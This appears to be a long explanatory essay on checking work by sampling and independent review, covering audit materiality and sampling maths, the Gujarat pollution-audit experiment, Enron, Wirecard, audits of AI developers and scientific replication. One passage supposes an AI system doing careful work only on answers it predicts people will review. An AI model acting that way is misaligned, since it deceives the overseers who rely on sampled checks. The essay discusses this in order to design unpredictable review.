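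AI systems might also provide the understanding. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, said in the interviews that he expects them to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. But a kernel does not check an explanation written in prose, so an overseer who accepts one is trusting the prover again. The risk is smaller when a formal proof exists. If an AI system claims that the proof never uses a certain assumption, the overseer can delete the assumption and rerun the checker.

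## How auditors judge accounts from a sample

An auditor examines a small part of a large company's accounts and gives an opinion on the whole. Nobody checks the accounts as thoroughly as Lean's kernel checks a formal proof, going through every step. The company may have recorded millions of sales and payments, and its managers will have made estimates that nobody can yet confirm, such as how many customers will never pay.

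### What the opinion claims

A favourable opinion, often called a clean one, states that the accounts are fair "in all material respects". An error is *material* if it is large or important enough to change the decisions of people who use the accounts, so accounts with a clean opinion may still contain many small errors.

Auditors in most countries follow a shared set of international standards, which national regulators adopt with minor changes. The Irish version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), requires an auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. This is a high level of assurance but not certainty, because most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". The auditor's opinion doesn't cover whether the company is well run or likely to survive.

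The standards do not set a numerical level for reasonable assurance. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), which applies to audits of companies listed in the United States, requires only that the auditor reduce the risk of missing a material misstatement to an "appropriately low level". An auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion, decline to give one or resign.

Auditors have much better access to evidence than referees do. Managers must agree to hand over all the relevant records and let the auditor question anyone in the company. The company pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, but the auditor is supposed to assume neither honesty nor dishonesty on the managers' part.

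### Setting materiality

A manufacturer might make $15 million a year before tax and have customers who owe it $10 million. Its auditor first asks where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. A bank can confirm the company's cash balance, but managers can exaggerate sales by inventing customers who owe money, so the $10 million is a greater risk than the cash.

The auditor then decides how large an error would matter. FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the British standard on materiality, gives example thresholds of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or spending for a non-profit organisation. For this company, 5% of pre-tax profit is $750,000. Other percentages may be reasonable, and an auditor may use a normal year's profit if this year's is unusually high or low.

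The limit for any one account has to be lower than $750,000, because errors add up. If customer balances and stock were each overstated by $400,000, neither error would be material alone, but together they would total $800,000. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* calls the lower limit for an account *tolerable misstatement*. Suppose the auditor sets it at $500,000 for the customer balances.

### Why a percentage is not enough

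By the 1990s some companies and auditors were treating any error below 5% as immaterial. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected this in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). In their example, several errors together overstate a company's profit by 4%, so it reports earnings of 52 cents a share instead of 50. If analysts had expected 51 cents, the errors would make the company appear to have beaten a forecast it had missed.

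The bulletin lists other ways in which a small error can matter. It might turn a loss into a profit, keep the company within the terms of a loan, or earn its managers a bonus. In each case the error moves a figure past a threshold that people care about, and the error's size is a poor guide to whether it does so. An error that hides an illegal payment can also be material at any size.

Managers can also exploit a fixed percentage. If auditors ignored every error below 5%, managers could overstate profits by 4% whenever it suited them. The SEC's staff argued that managers who deliberately adjust their profits presumably expect investors to care about the difference. This argument is persuasive, but it applies only to deliberate errors. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts, including the bulletin's architect, Lynn Turner, thought it had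 fared well after 25 years.

Auditors still need a dollar amount to plan their tests, and the PCAOB accepts that it is usually impractical to design tests for errors that matter only because of their nature, not their size. Suppose a $30,000 bribe is recorded as a consulting fee in a $10 million expense account. A random sample of 60 draws, with every dollar equally likely to be drawn, would miss the bribe about 84% of the time. Auditors can't consider whether an error hides something illegal until they have found the error.

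### Testing the company's own controls

Most companies have controls meant to stop errors before they reach the accounts. A manufacturer might require a supervisor to match every invoice with a delivery note. If this control works, the auditor can do less testing of the invoices themselves.

To test a control, such as a supervisor's check of each invoice, an auditor takes a sample of invoices and looks for evidence that a supervisor checked each one. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the auditor can tolerate a control that fails up to 5% of the time, and finds no failures in a sample of 60. A control that failed 5% of the time would produce this result with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the auditor may conclude that the true failure rate is probably below 5%.

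The PCAOB treats two failures in the sample of 60 as too many. That is a failure rate of only 3.3%, but a control that failed 5% of the time would produce two or fewer failures in about 42% of such samples, so the result would give the auditor little reason to think the control was good enough.

A figure may be correct even if a control failed, since an invoice that nobody checked can still be right. The auditor therefore usually tests some figures directly as well.

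### Drawing dollars at random

*Monetary unit sampling* treats the $10 million as ten million separate dollars, each equally likely to be drawn, and the auditor examines the whole balance that contains each drawn dollar. A customer who owes $400,000 is therefore a thousand times as likely to come up on any draw as one who owes $400. If the auditor picked customers at random instead, the two would be equally likely to come up.

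To check a balance, the auditor might ask the customer how much it owes. If the customer does not reply, a later payment may serve as evidence. XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), the New Zealand version of the international standard, requires auditors to count an item as an error if they cannot test it at all, so a company cannot keep a suspicious balance out of the error count by losing the file.

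Suppose $500,000 of the $10 million is fictitious, so that 5% of the dollars are wrong. Each draw has a 95% chance of missing them, and the chance that all 60 draws miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing the account therefore needs about 60 draws.

Overstatements of this total size are hardest to detect when they consist of fictitious balances. If every balance were instead about 5% too high, the total error would be similar, but the auditor would find an overstatement in the first balance sampled.

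By design, the sample often misses smaller errors. If $100,000 were fictitious, all 60 draws would miss it about 55% of the time, but the auditor can easily tolerate an error of that size. If $1 million were fictitious, they would all miss it only about 0.2% of the time.

The number of draws hardly depends on the size of the account if the tolerable share of error stays the same. Sixty draws would also be enough for $10 billion of balances if the auditor could tolerate an error of 5%, or $500 million. But if the limit stayed at $500,000, an error in one dollar out of every 20,000 would reach it, and the auditor would need about 60,000 draws.

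### From the sample to an opinion

An auditor who finds errors in a sample has to estimate how much error there is in the whole account. In a PCAOB example, an auditor tests 50 of 1,000 items and finds they are overstated by $3,000 in total. The sample is one-twentieth of the items, so the auditor estimates that the whole account is overstated by $60,000.

With monetary unit sampling, each of the 60 draws represents about $167,000 of the $10 million. Suppose the only error the auditor finds is a balance recorded as $1,000 when the customer owes $750. That balance is overstated by a quarter, so the auditor estimates that the whole account is overstated by a quarter of $167,000, or about $42,000.

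This is far below the tolerable $500,000, but the auditor had chosen 60 draws on the assumption that they would reveal no errors. A standard calculation that allows for an unlucky sample, at the same 5% risk, gives an upper limit of about $570,000, so the auditor would normally have to do more work before accepting the account.

XRB allows an auditor to treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances, though managers often want to explain errors that way. The auditor must first do extra tests that show with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the account is unaffected. The auditor also has to find out why each error happened. If several came from the same warehouse, it may make sense to test everything from that warehouse. If someone made them deliberately, the auditor has to reconsider other evidence from the company too.

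Finally, the auditor adds up the errors that managers have not corrected, including those estimated from samples, and considers their size and nature. If the total is not material and there is enough evidence, the auditor can give a clean opinion. Readers of the accounts see this opinion, but it does not include a probability that the accounts are right.

### How the risks combine

The auditor needs 60 draws if the sample is the only protection against a material error. In practice there are others, and auditors often describe how they combine with a simple model:

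audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. If these are 80%, 50% and 12.5%, the audit risk is their product, 5%. The auditor can directly reduce only the detection risk, by doing more or better tests.

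The PCAOB splits detection risk in two because auditors use *analytical procedures* as well as sampling, such as checking whether sales revenue fits the number of goods shipped. The table assumes an inherent risk of 100% and a target audit risk of 5%. It shows the number of draws needed if 5% of the dollars are wrong.

| Chance that controls fail | Chance that analytical procedures miss the error | Risk the sample may take | Draws needed |
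|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 45 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 32 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 14 |

The fourth row requires barely a third as many draws as the first, but only because the auditor believes that the controls would catch half of all material errors and that analytical procedures would catch 70% of the rest. The PCAOB describes these figures as subjective assessments and warns that the model leaves out some relevant factors. The model's result is therefore only as reliable as the auditor's judgements, even if it looks precise.

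Multiplying the risks also assumes that the protections fail independently, but fraud by senior managers can defeat several at once. The managers can override the controls and adjust other records so that the analytical procedures don't detect the fraud. An auditor who had planned on 22 draws would then have a 32% chance of missing a $500,000 fraud, instead of the intended 5%. If the managers also forged the documents behind the drawn balances, the chance could be close to 100%.

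Even when the model's figures are right, the chance that a clean opinion is wrong can be higher than the audit risk. As with a referee's approval, that chance also depends on how many of the submissions were sound to begin with. Suppose 800 of 1,000 companies give their auditors materially wrong accounts, and the auditors miss the errors in 50 of them and give those companies clean opinions. The audit risk is 5% (50 of 1,000). But if the other 200 companies also get clean opinions, 50 of the 250 clean opinions (20%) are wrong.

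### Errors that no larger sample would find

A sample of the recorded balances cannot reveal something the company never recorded, so the auditor needs another source that would include the missing item. To look for bills that the manufacturer left out of its accounts, the auditor can examine payments it made after the end of the year, since some may settle those bills. Shipping documents can similarly reveal sales missing from the books.

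An auditor can also look at a false document and believe it. The PCAOB calls this *nonsampling risk* because it would remain even if the auditor examined every item. The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic when managers are deceiving the auditor, who may have no other record to check a well-made forgery against.

### Why this fails for an ordinary proof

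Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and one of them contains a fatal error. A referee who checks 60 steps at random has a 0.6% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the referee would need to check 9,500 steps, which would save hardly any work.

If all 60 sampled steps are correct, the referee can conclude that probably fewer than 5% of the steps are wrong. A result like this may be good enough for accounts, but the proof could still contain almost 500 wrong steps, and one could be enough to leave the theorem unproved.

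The mathematics of sampling is the same for accounts and proofs. Sixty draws would be even less likely to find one wrong dollar among ten million than one wrong step in a proof, but an auditor doesn't need to find that dollar. An error in an account changes the total only by its own amount, so the auditor can set a limit and ignore anything smaller. A proof has no equivalent limit, because a single wrong step can invalidate it. Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, for example, failed because of one pair of colour swaps.

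Some errors in proofs are harmless. Most of the 800 mistakes Laurel Appel found in the hand analysis for the four colour theorem were typing errors. But to know that a mistake is harmless, someone has to understand how the rest of the proof depends on that step.

Auditors normally examine every balance that could by itself contain more than the tolerable error, and sample the rest. A referee does something similar by opening a 70-page paper at the page where the difficulty must lie. However, the auditor knows that a recorded balance of $400 cannot be overstated by more than $400 unless the company actually owes the customer money. The referee cannot put a similar limit on the damage that an error in a skipped lemma could do.

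Computer scientists have found a way to check formal proofs by random sampling. In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the prover rewrites the proof in a longer form that spreads any error through much of the text. The method relies partly on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most 100 can agree at no more than 100 points. If the prover writes out the values of one at 10,000 points, replacing it with another such polynomial changes at least 99% of the values. Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992 that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols from a suitably rewritten proof, however long it is. If no valid proof exists, the checker rejects at least half the time whatever the prover writes, so the chance of passing twenty independent checks is less than one in a million. The prover has to fix the text before the checker chooses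 where to look, and someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one.

### Where sampling does transfer

Auditors' methods can work well for AI output that consists of many separate pieces. Suppose a company uses an AI system to sort 100,000 customer refunds of about the same value, and a wrong decision about one refund does not affect the others. If people check 300 decisions at random and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the decisions are wrong. The company can decide whether it can accept an error rate that high.

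The same sample would be much less useful if one mistake could cause most of the damage. An AI agent might carry out 100,000 commands on a company's computers, one of which deletes the only backup. A random check of 300 commands would have a 0.3% chance of including that command. Here it makes more sense to check every command that can delete data, just as auditors examine all very large balances.

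Sampling works better for a test set for AI provers. A few faulty formal statements in a set of 5,000 will change a system's overall score only slightly. If reviewers draw 60 statements at random, compare each with the original problem and find no faults, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the whole set is faulty. That may be enough to compare two systems whose scores are 30 points apart, but it cannot show that a system has solved any particular problem, because the formal statement of that problem may be faulty.

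The prover must also be unable to predict what people will check. XRB warns auditors who choose items by hand against predictable habits, such as avoiding documents that are hard to find or always choosing the first entry on a page. A dishonest manager who knew the habit could put the false entries elsewhere. An AI system that could tell which of its answers people would review might do careful work only on those. The colour-blind woman avoids giving advance notice by tossing her coin in secret. Reviewers can do the same by drawing the sample after the system has finished and can no longer change its answers.

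Reviewers also need a way to judge each answer they sample. An auditor can ask a customer how much it owes, but someone reviewing an AI system's medical advice may have to wait months to learn whether the advice was right.

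## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that needs an audit normally chooses the auditor, pays the fee and keeps the records that the auditor examines. An auditor who gives an unfavourable opinion may lose the client, whereas one who passes false accounts suffers only if somebody finds out. Suppose a client is worth $20 million to an audit firm over ten years, and passing its false accounts would cost the firm $100 million if the fraud were discovered. The firm makes more money by passing the accounts if the chance of discovery is 5%, which gives an expected cost of $5 million, but does better to reject them if the chance is 30%, which raises the expected cost to $30 million.

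Few auditors are probably this calculating. But Max Bazerman and other psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who was supposed to measure their pollution three times a year. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

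The experiment covered 473 plants. A random half of them (233) got a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
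4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also had the engineers recheck some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor can invent a reading just under the limit without visiting the chimney, and such a reading attracts little attention.

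The table gives approximate results for all pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was under.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that an auditor passed a reading over the limit | 65% | 14% |
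| Chance that a reading the auditor passed was within the limit | 66% | 92% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of all readings to 5%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported differently in each, so the drop cannot be explained just by the new system attracting firms that were more honest.

Average pollution at the plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or by between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities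 of about a tenth of the plants.

The experiment tested the first three changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each of random assignment, central payment and backchecks contributed. When the bonuses started a year later, reported pollution jumped at the plants in the new system. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient, and without backchecks a plant could more easily bribe its auditor. This is plausible, but a government that copied only one of the changes could not count on the same results.

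### Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. These fees together were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron mattered far more to the firm's Houston office and to the partner in charge of the audit. A large firm can therefore look independent of a client when the people making the decisions depend on that client.

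The audit of Enron's 1997 accounts shows how this dependence could affect a judgement. Andersen's team proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's profit by $51 million, almost half of the $105 million it reported, and Enron declined to make them. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that the team had decided the $51 million was not material because it was less than 8% of the profit in a normal year. The rules on materiality allowed that comparison, but it also suited Enron.

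Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its own chief financial officer ran. Carl Bass, a technical specialist at Enron's auditor, Andersen, objected to some of the accounting. In February 2001 senior partners at Andersen discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to keep it. One partner wrote in notes that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained about Bass, Andersen took him off its work for the company. In November Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million.

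Nobody can prove that fees changed any of these decisions. But Andersen's own staff had noticed several of the problems, so checking a larger sample would not have helped much. Andersen lost nearly all its business in 2002, which cost its partners far more than Enron could have paid them, but the risk of such a loss had not been enough to make them act on what they knew.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have large sums in Asian bank accounts that a trustee managed for it. EY, another of the largest accounting firms, approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had not asked OCBC, a bank in Singapore, to confirm directly that it held up to €1 billion for Wirecard. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee.

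Wirecard later said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said in June 2020 that the documents showing this were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. The company then admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency.

A bank has little reason to lie about a balance, but a trustee who is helping with a fraud will confirm one whether or not it exists. *c* and *e* are then equal in the formula for what a pass is worth, so the confirmation is no evidence that the balance exists, and more documents from the same trustee would not have helped.

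Paying EY from a central pool would not have solved this, since an auditor with no financial ties to Wirecard could also have believed the trustee. A backcheck might have worked if a second team had independently found OCBC's contact details and written to the bank. EY described the affair as an elaborate fraud designed to deceive it. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

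### Reforms and inspections

After Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of companies listed in the United States from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor and setting the fee, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audits. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not agree. Germany tightened its rule after Wirecard so that listed companies have to change firms after ten years, but in both countries the company still pays its auditor.

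The PCAOB's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four firms' audits that they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, the rates ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG. At each of the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, about a third of the audits examined had serious deficiencies.

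An audit is deficient, in this sense, if the auditor did not get enough evidence to support the opinion. This is like a referee approving a theorem without checking the key lemma. The theorem may still be true. Similarly, the PCAOB (2026), which reported deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, warned that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were materially wrong. An audit without a deficiency can also miss a fraud. The 8% figure therefore does not measure how many clean opinions are wrong. It also does not measure the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky.

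The sudden improvement in inspection results is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that random variation would produce an improvement this large between 2024 and 2025 only once in 14,000 times. Auditors may have improved, but the PCAOB, which inspects them, changed too. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the board and the inspection programme had been mostly reconstituted, and Ellis (2026), in a Canadian trade publication, reports that the PCAOB's budget had been cut.

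PCAOB inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The rate is still high, which is some evidence against general leniency, but inspectors could have become easier on the largest firms. The PCAOB could test this by giving a new team a random mixture of files from 2024 and 2025, without telling them what the first inspectors found.

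### Audits of AI developers

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The law, SB 315, requires a developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer except the fee, which cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, unredacted versions of documents the developer has published.

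The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and whether its internal controls are adequate for that purpose. A developer could presumably pass with a mediocre plan, much as a program can meet a mediocre specification. The developer must publish the audit's results, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

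These rules resemble those for financial auditors after Enron, except that no inspector like the PCAOB checks the AI auditors' work. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which developers would still hire the auditors, but the government would license and oversee them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, is voluntary and much vaguer. Each company promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether its safety controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method. This leaves the companies to choose their auditors and negotiate fees and access. The auditor reports a bad finding to a committee of the company's own board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the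 problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the deal for leaving a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, although her company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group, while a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for much of its income, but the same was true of Andersen and Enron. It matters more whether Accenture's evaluators, or their managers, would suffer if Anthropic took its business elsewhere.

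Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the evaluator more independence. METR says it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it has other sources of money. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. Another evaluator, SecureBio, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

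METR can therefore embarrass Anthropic with a bad finding, but it cannot make the company delay a model. It also depends on Anthropic for access, which may matter as much to an evaluator as a fee does to an accountant.

None of these arrangements includes the changes that worked in Gujarat. A government could pay evaluators from a levy on developers and choose which evaluator goes to which company. Random assignment would be difficult, because few organisations can do the work and an evaluator may need months to learn how a company operates. Backchecks look more practical, because a second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on a saved copy of the same model. In Gujarat, the engineers had to measure smoke and waste water that could change from one week to the next. But more accurate reports would probably have done little to reduce pollution there if the regulator had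 been unable to punish plants. Of the arrangements for AI developers, only the Illinois law lets a public authority impose a penalty.

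## Replication and registered reports in science

In Gujarat, engineers caught false pollution readings by measuring again at the same plants. The referee of a scientific paper can seldom repeat the measurements. A patient enough referee could confirm every step of a proof by reading it, but a paper about an experiment describes events in a laboratory or clinic that the referee did not see.

### What a referee can see

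A referee can judge whether an experiment could answer its question, whether the statistics are sensible, and whether the results support the conclusions, but cannot see whether the authors invented participants, dropped a few without saying so, or measured five outcomes and reported only the one that worked.

*International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* counts two cases from the early 2010s among the events that led psychologists to reform their methods. In both cases, referees had approved the work. Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events, but independent teams could not repeat his results. Critics mostly attributed his findings to the freedom researchers have in designing and analysing a study. Diederik Stapel admitted making up data.

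If authors share their data, other people can at least repeat the calculations. Scientists often call this *reproduction*, and use *replication* for repeating a study with new data. Even reproduction can be hard. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from one leading journal. Teams fully succeeded 58% of the time when they started from the original authors' final dataset, but only 28% of the time when they started from the raw data, mainly because it was hard to reconstruct how the original authors had cleaned the data and decided whom to exclude.

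These discrepancies are often harmless. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* describes a check of 25 earlier articles from the same journal. At first, 16 of them had at least one value that was off by more than 10%. After the checkers asked the authors for help, 37 of the 789 values still did not match, but these mismatches did not seem to undermine the articles' conclusions.

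Reproduction cannot detect invented data, though. If someone makes up a spreadsheet and analyses it correctly, anybody can reproduce the analysis. To find out whether the effect is real, someone has to collect new data.

### How many significant findings are true

Scientists usually call a result *statistically significant* if a result at least that strong would turn up no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. The *power* of a study is its chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real. These are the two error rates in the formula for what a pass is worth, with power as *c* and the 5% threshold as *e*:

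share of significant findings that are true = (power × *p*) / (power × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses and 100 of them are true:

| | 80% power | 35% power |
|---|---|---|
| True effects that come out significant | 80 | 35 |
| False effects that come out significant | 45 | 45 |
| Share of significant findings that are true | 64% | 44% |

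Small studies therefore do more harm than missing real effects, because a larger share of what they do find is false.

The 5% assumes that researchers run one test and report it. Suppose someone studying whether naps improve memory gives people five different memory tests and reports whichever one shows an effect. If naps do nothing and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Even if this researcher never missed a real effect, only a third of the significant findings would then be true. (Scores on different memory tests tend to rise and fall together, so the real rate would be somewhere between 5% and 23%.)

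The epidemiologist John Ioannidis used reasoning of this kind in 2005 to argue that more than half of published findings were probably false. His argument depended on guesses about *p*, power and bias. Nobody knows what share of the hypotheses scientists test are true, and 10% could be much too low for some fields. Replication tests the reliability of published findings more directly.

### The large replication projects

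*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Each replication team normally took the last experiment in a paper and chose one key result. The team asked the original authors for their materials and for comments on its plan, and posted the plan publicly before collecting data. Another analyst then repeated the team's analysis.

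On average, the replications had a 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a positive result. If all of these results had been true and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have found a significant effect in the same direction, but only 35 did.

Later projects used similar methods:

| Project | What the teams repeated | Share that replicated | Effect size compared with the original |
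|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 36% | About half |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 laboratory experiments | 61% | About two-thirds |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 social science experiments | 62% | About half |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments from 23 papers | 40% of positive effects | About 15% |
| SCORE, 2026 | Claims from 164 papers in 54 journals | 49% | About 40% |

The third column counts significant results in the original direction, except for cancer biology, where an effect had to pass at least three of five tests. The last column mixes averages and medians, so small differences in it mean little.

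Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated every experiment of a certain type that two leading journals had published over four years. Eleven of the 18 replications succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 83%. Camerer and colleagues suggested that economics experiments might replicate more often than psychology experiments because economists pay participants according to their choices and do not deceive them, but they thought it too early for strong conclusions about the two fields. SCORE's results give little support to the idea. Economics had the lowest rate of the six disciplines in SCORE, at 42.5%, though not all of the economics papers were laboratory experiments and the differences between disciplines could easily be due to chance.

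SCORE is the largest of these projects. The US defence research agency DARPA started it to find out whether people and machines can predict which findings are credible. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in SCORE's replications. A correlation of 0.25 means that one measurement accounts for about 6% of the variation in another, while 0.10 means about 1%. So even a finding that holds up may be too weak to be much practical use.

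None of these figures is an error rate for science as a whole. The projects mostly tried to replicate positive results, and the teams tended to choose studies they had the resources to run. SCORE began with 3,900 papers and completed replications for 164.

The cancer project shows how much practical problems can affect which studies get replicated. Errington, Denis and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and managed 50 from 23, as they explain in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021). The data they needed to plan the replications properly were publicly available for just four of the 193. The results in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) therefore come from experiments that people could still work out how to repeat.

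### What predicted success

The Open Science Collaboration found that the original authors' expertise had almost no relationship with whether a psychology finding replicated. Even an expert can get a misleading result by chance from a small sample. In mathematics, by contrast, referees give established authors the benefit of the doubt, and probably have some reason to.

The strength of the original evidence was a better guide to whether a finding would replicate. The *p-value* is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. In psychology, 63% of findings with an original p-value below 0.001 replicated, compared with 18% of those above 0.04. Findings that people rated as surprising replicated less often, as the formula would predict, because a surprising hypothesis usually starts with a lower chance of being true.

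Other researchers could also often tell which findings were weak. Before some of the replications, people familiar with the field bet money on the results. In economics the bets were too optimistic, implying an average success rate of 75%, and did not reliably predict which studies would replicate. But in the project on *Nature* and *Science*, the bets predicted very accurately which findings would replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). If outsiders could spot these weak findings from the published papers, the journals' referees could presumably have spotted some of them too.

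### How the criterion changes the count

Suppose a study of 40 people finds a correlation of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.10 to 0.63. A replication with 400 people finds a correlation of 0.15, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.24. Did the finding replicate?

The new result is significant and in the same direction as the original, so by the most common criterion the finding replicated. The new result also lies inside the original study's interval. But the original 0.40 is far outside the replication's interval, so someone who cares about the size of the effect would say the finding did not replicate. Which answer is more useful depends on the decision. A psychologist testing a theory may care only that the effect exists, while a school deciding whether to pay for a programme needs to know how large the effect is.

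Replication rates depend heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to SCORE's replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect lay inside the replication's interval. The highest came from pooling the two studies and testing the combined result, which counts the original study as evidence for itself. In the psychology project, the rate was 36% by statistical significance, 39% by the replication teams' own judgement, 47% by whether the replication's interval included the original effect, and 68% by pooling.

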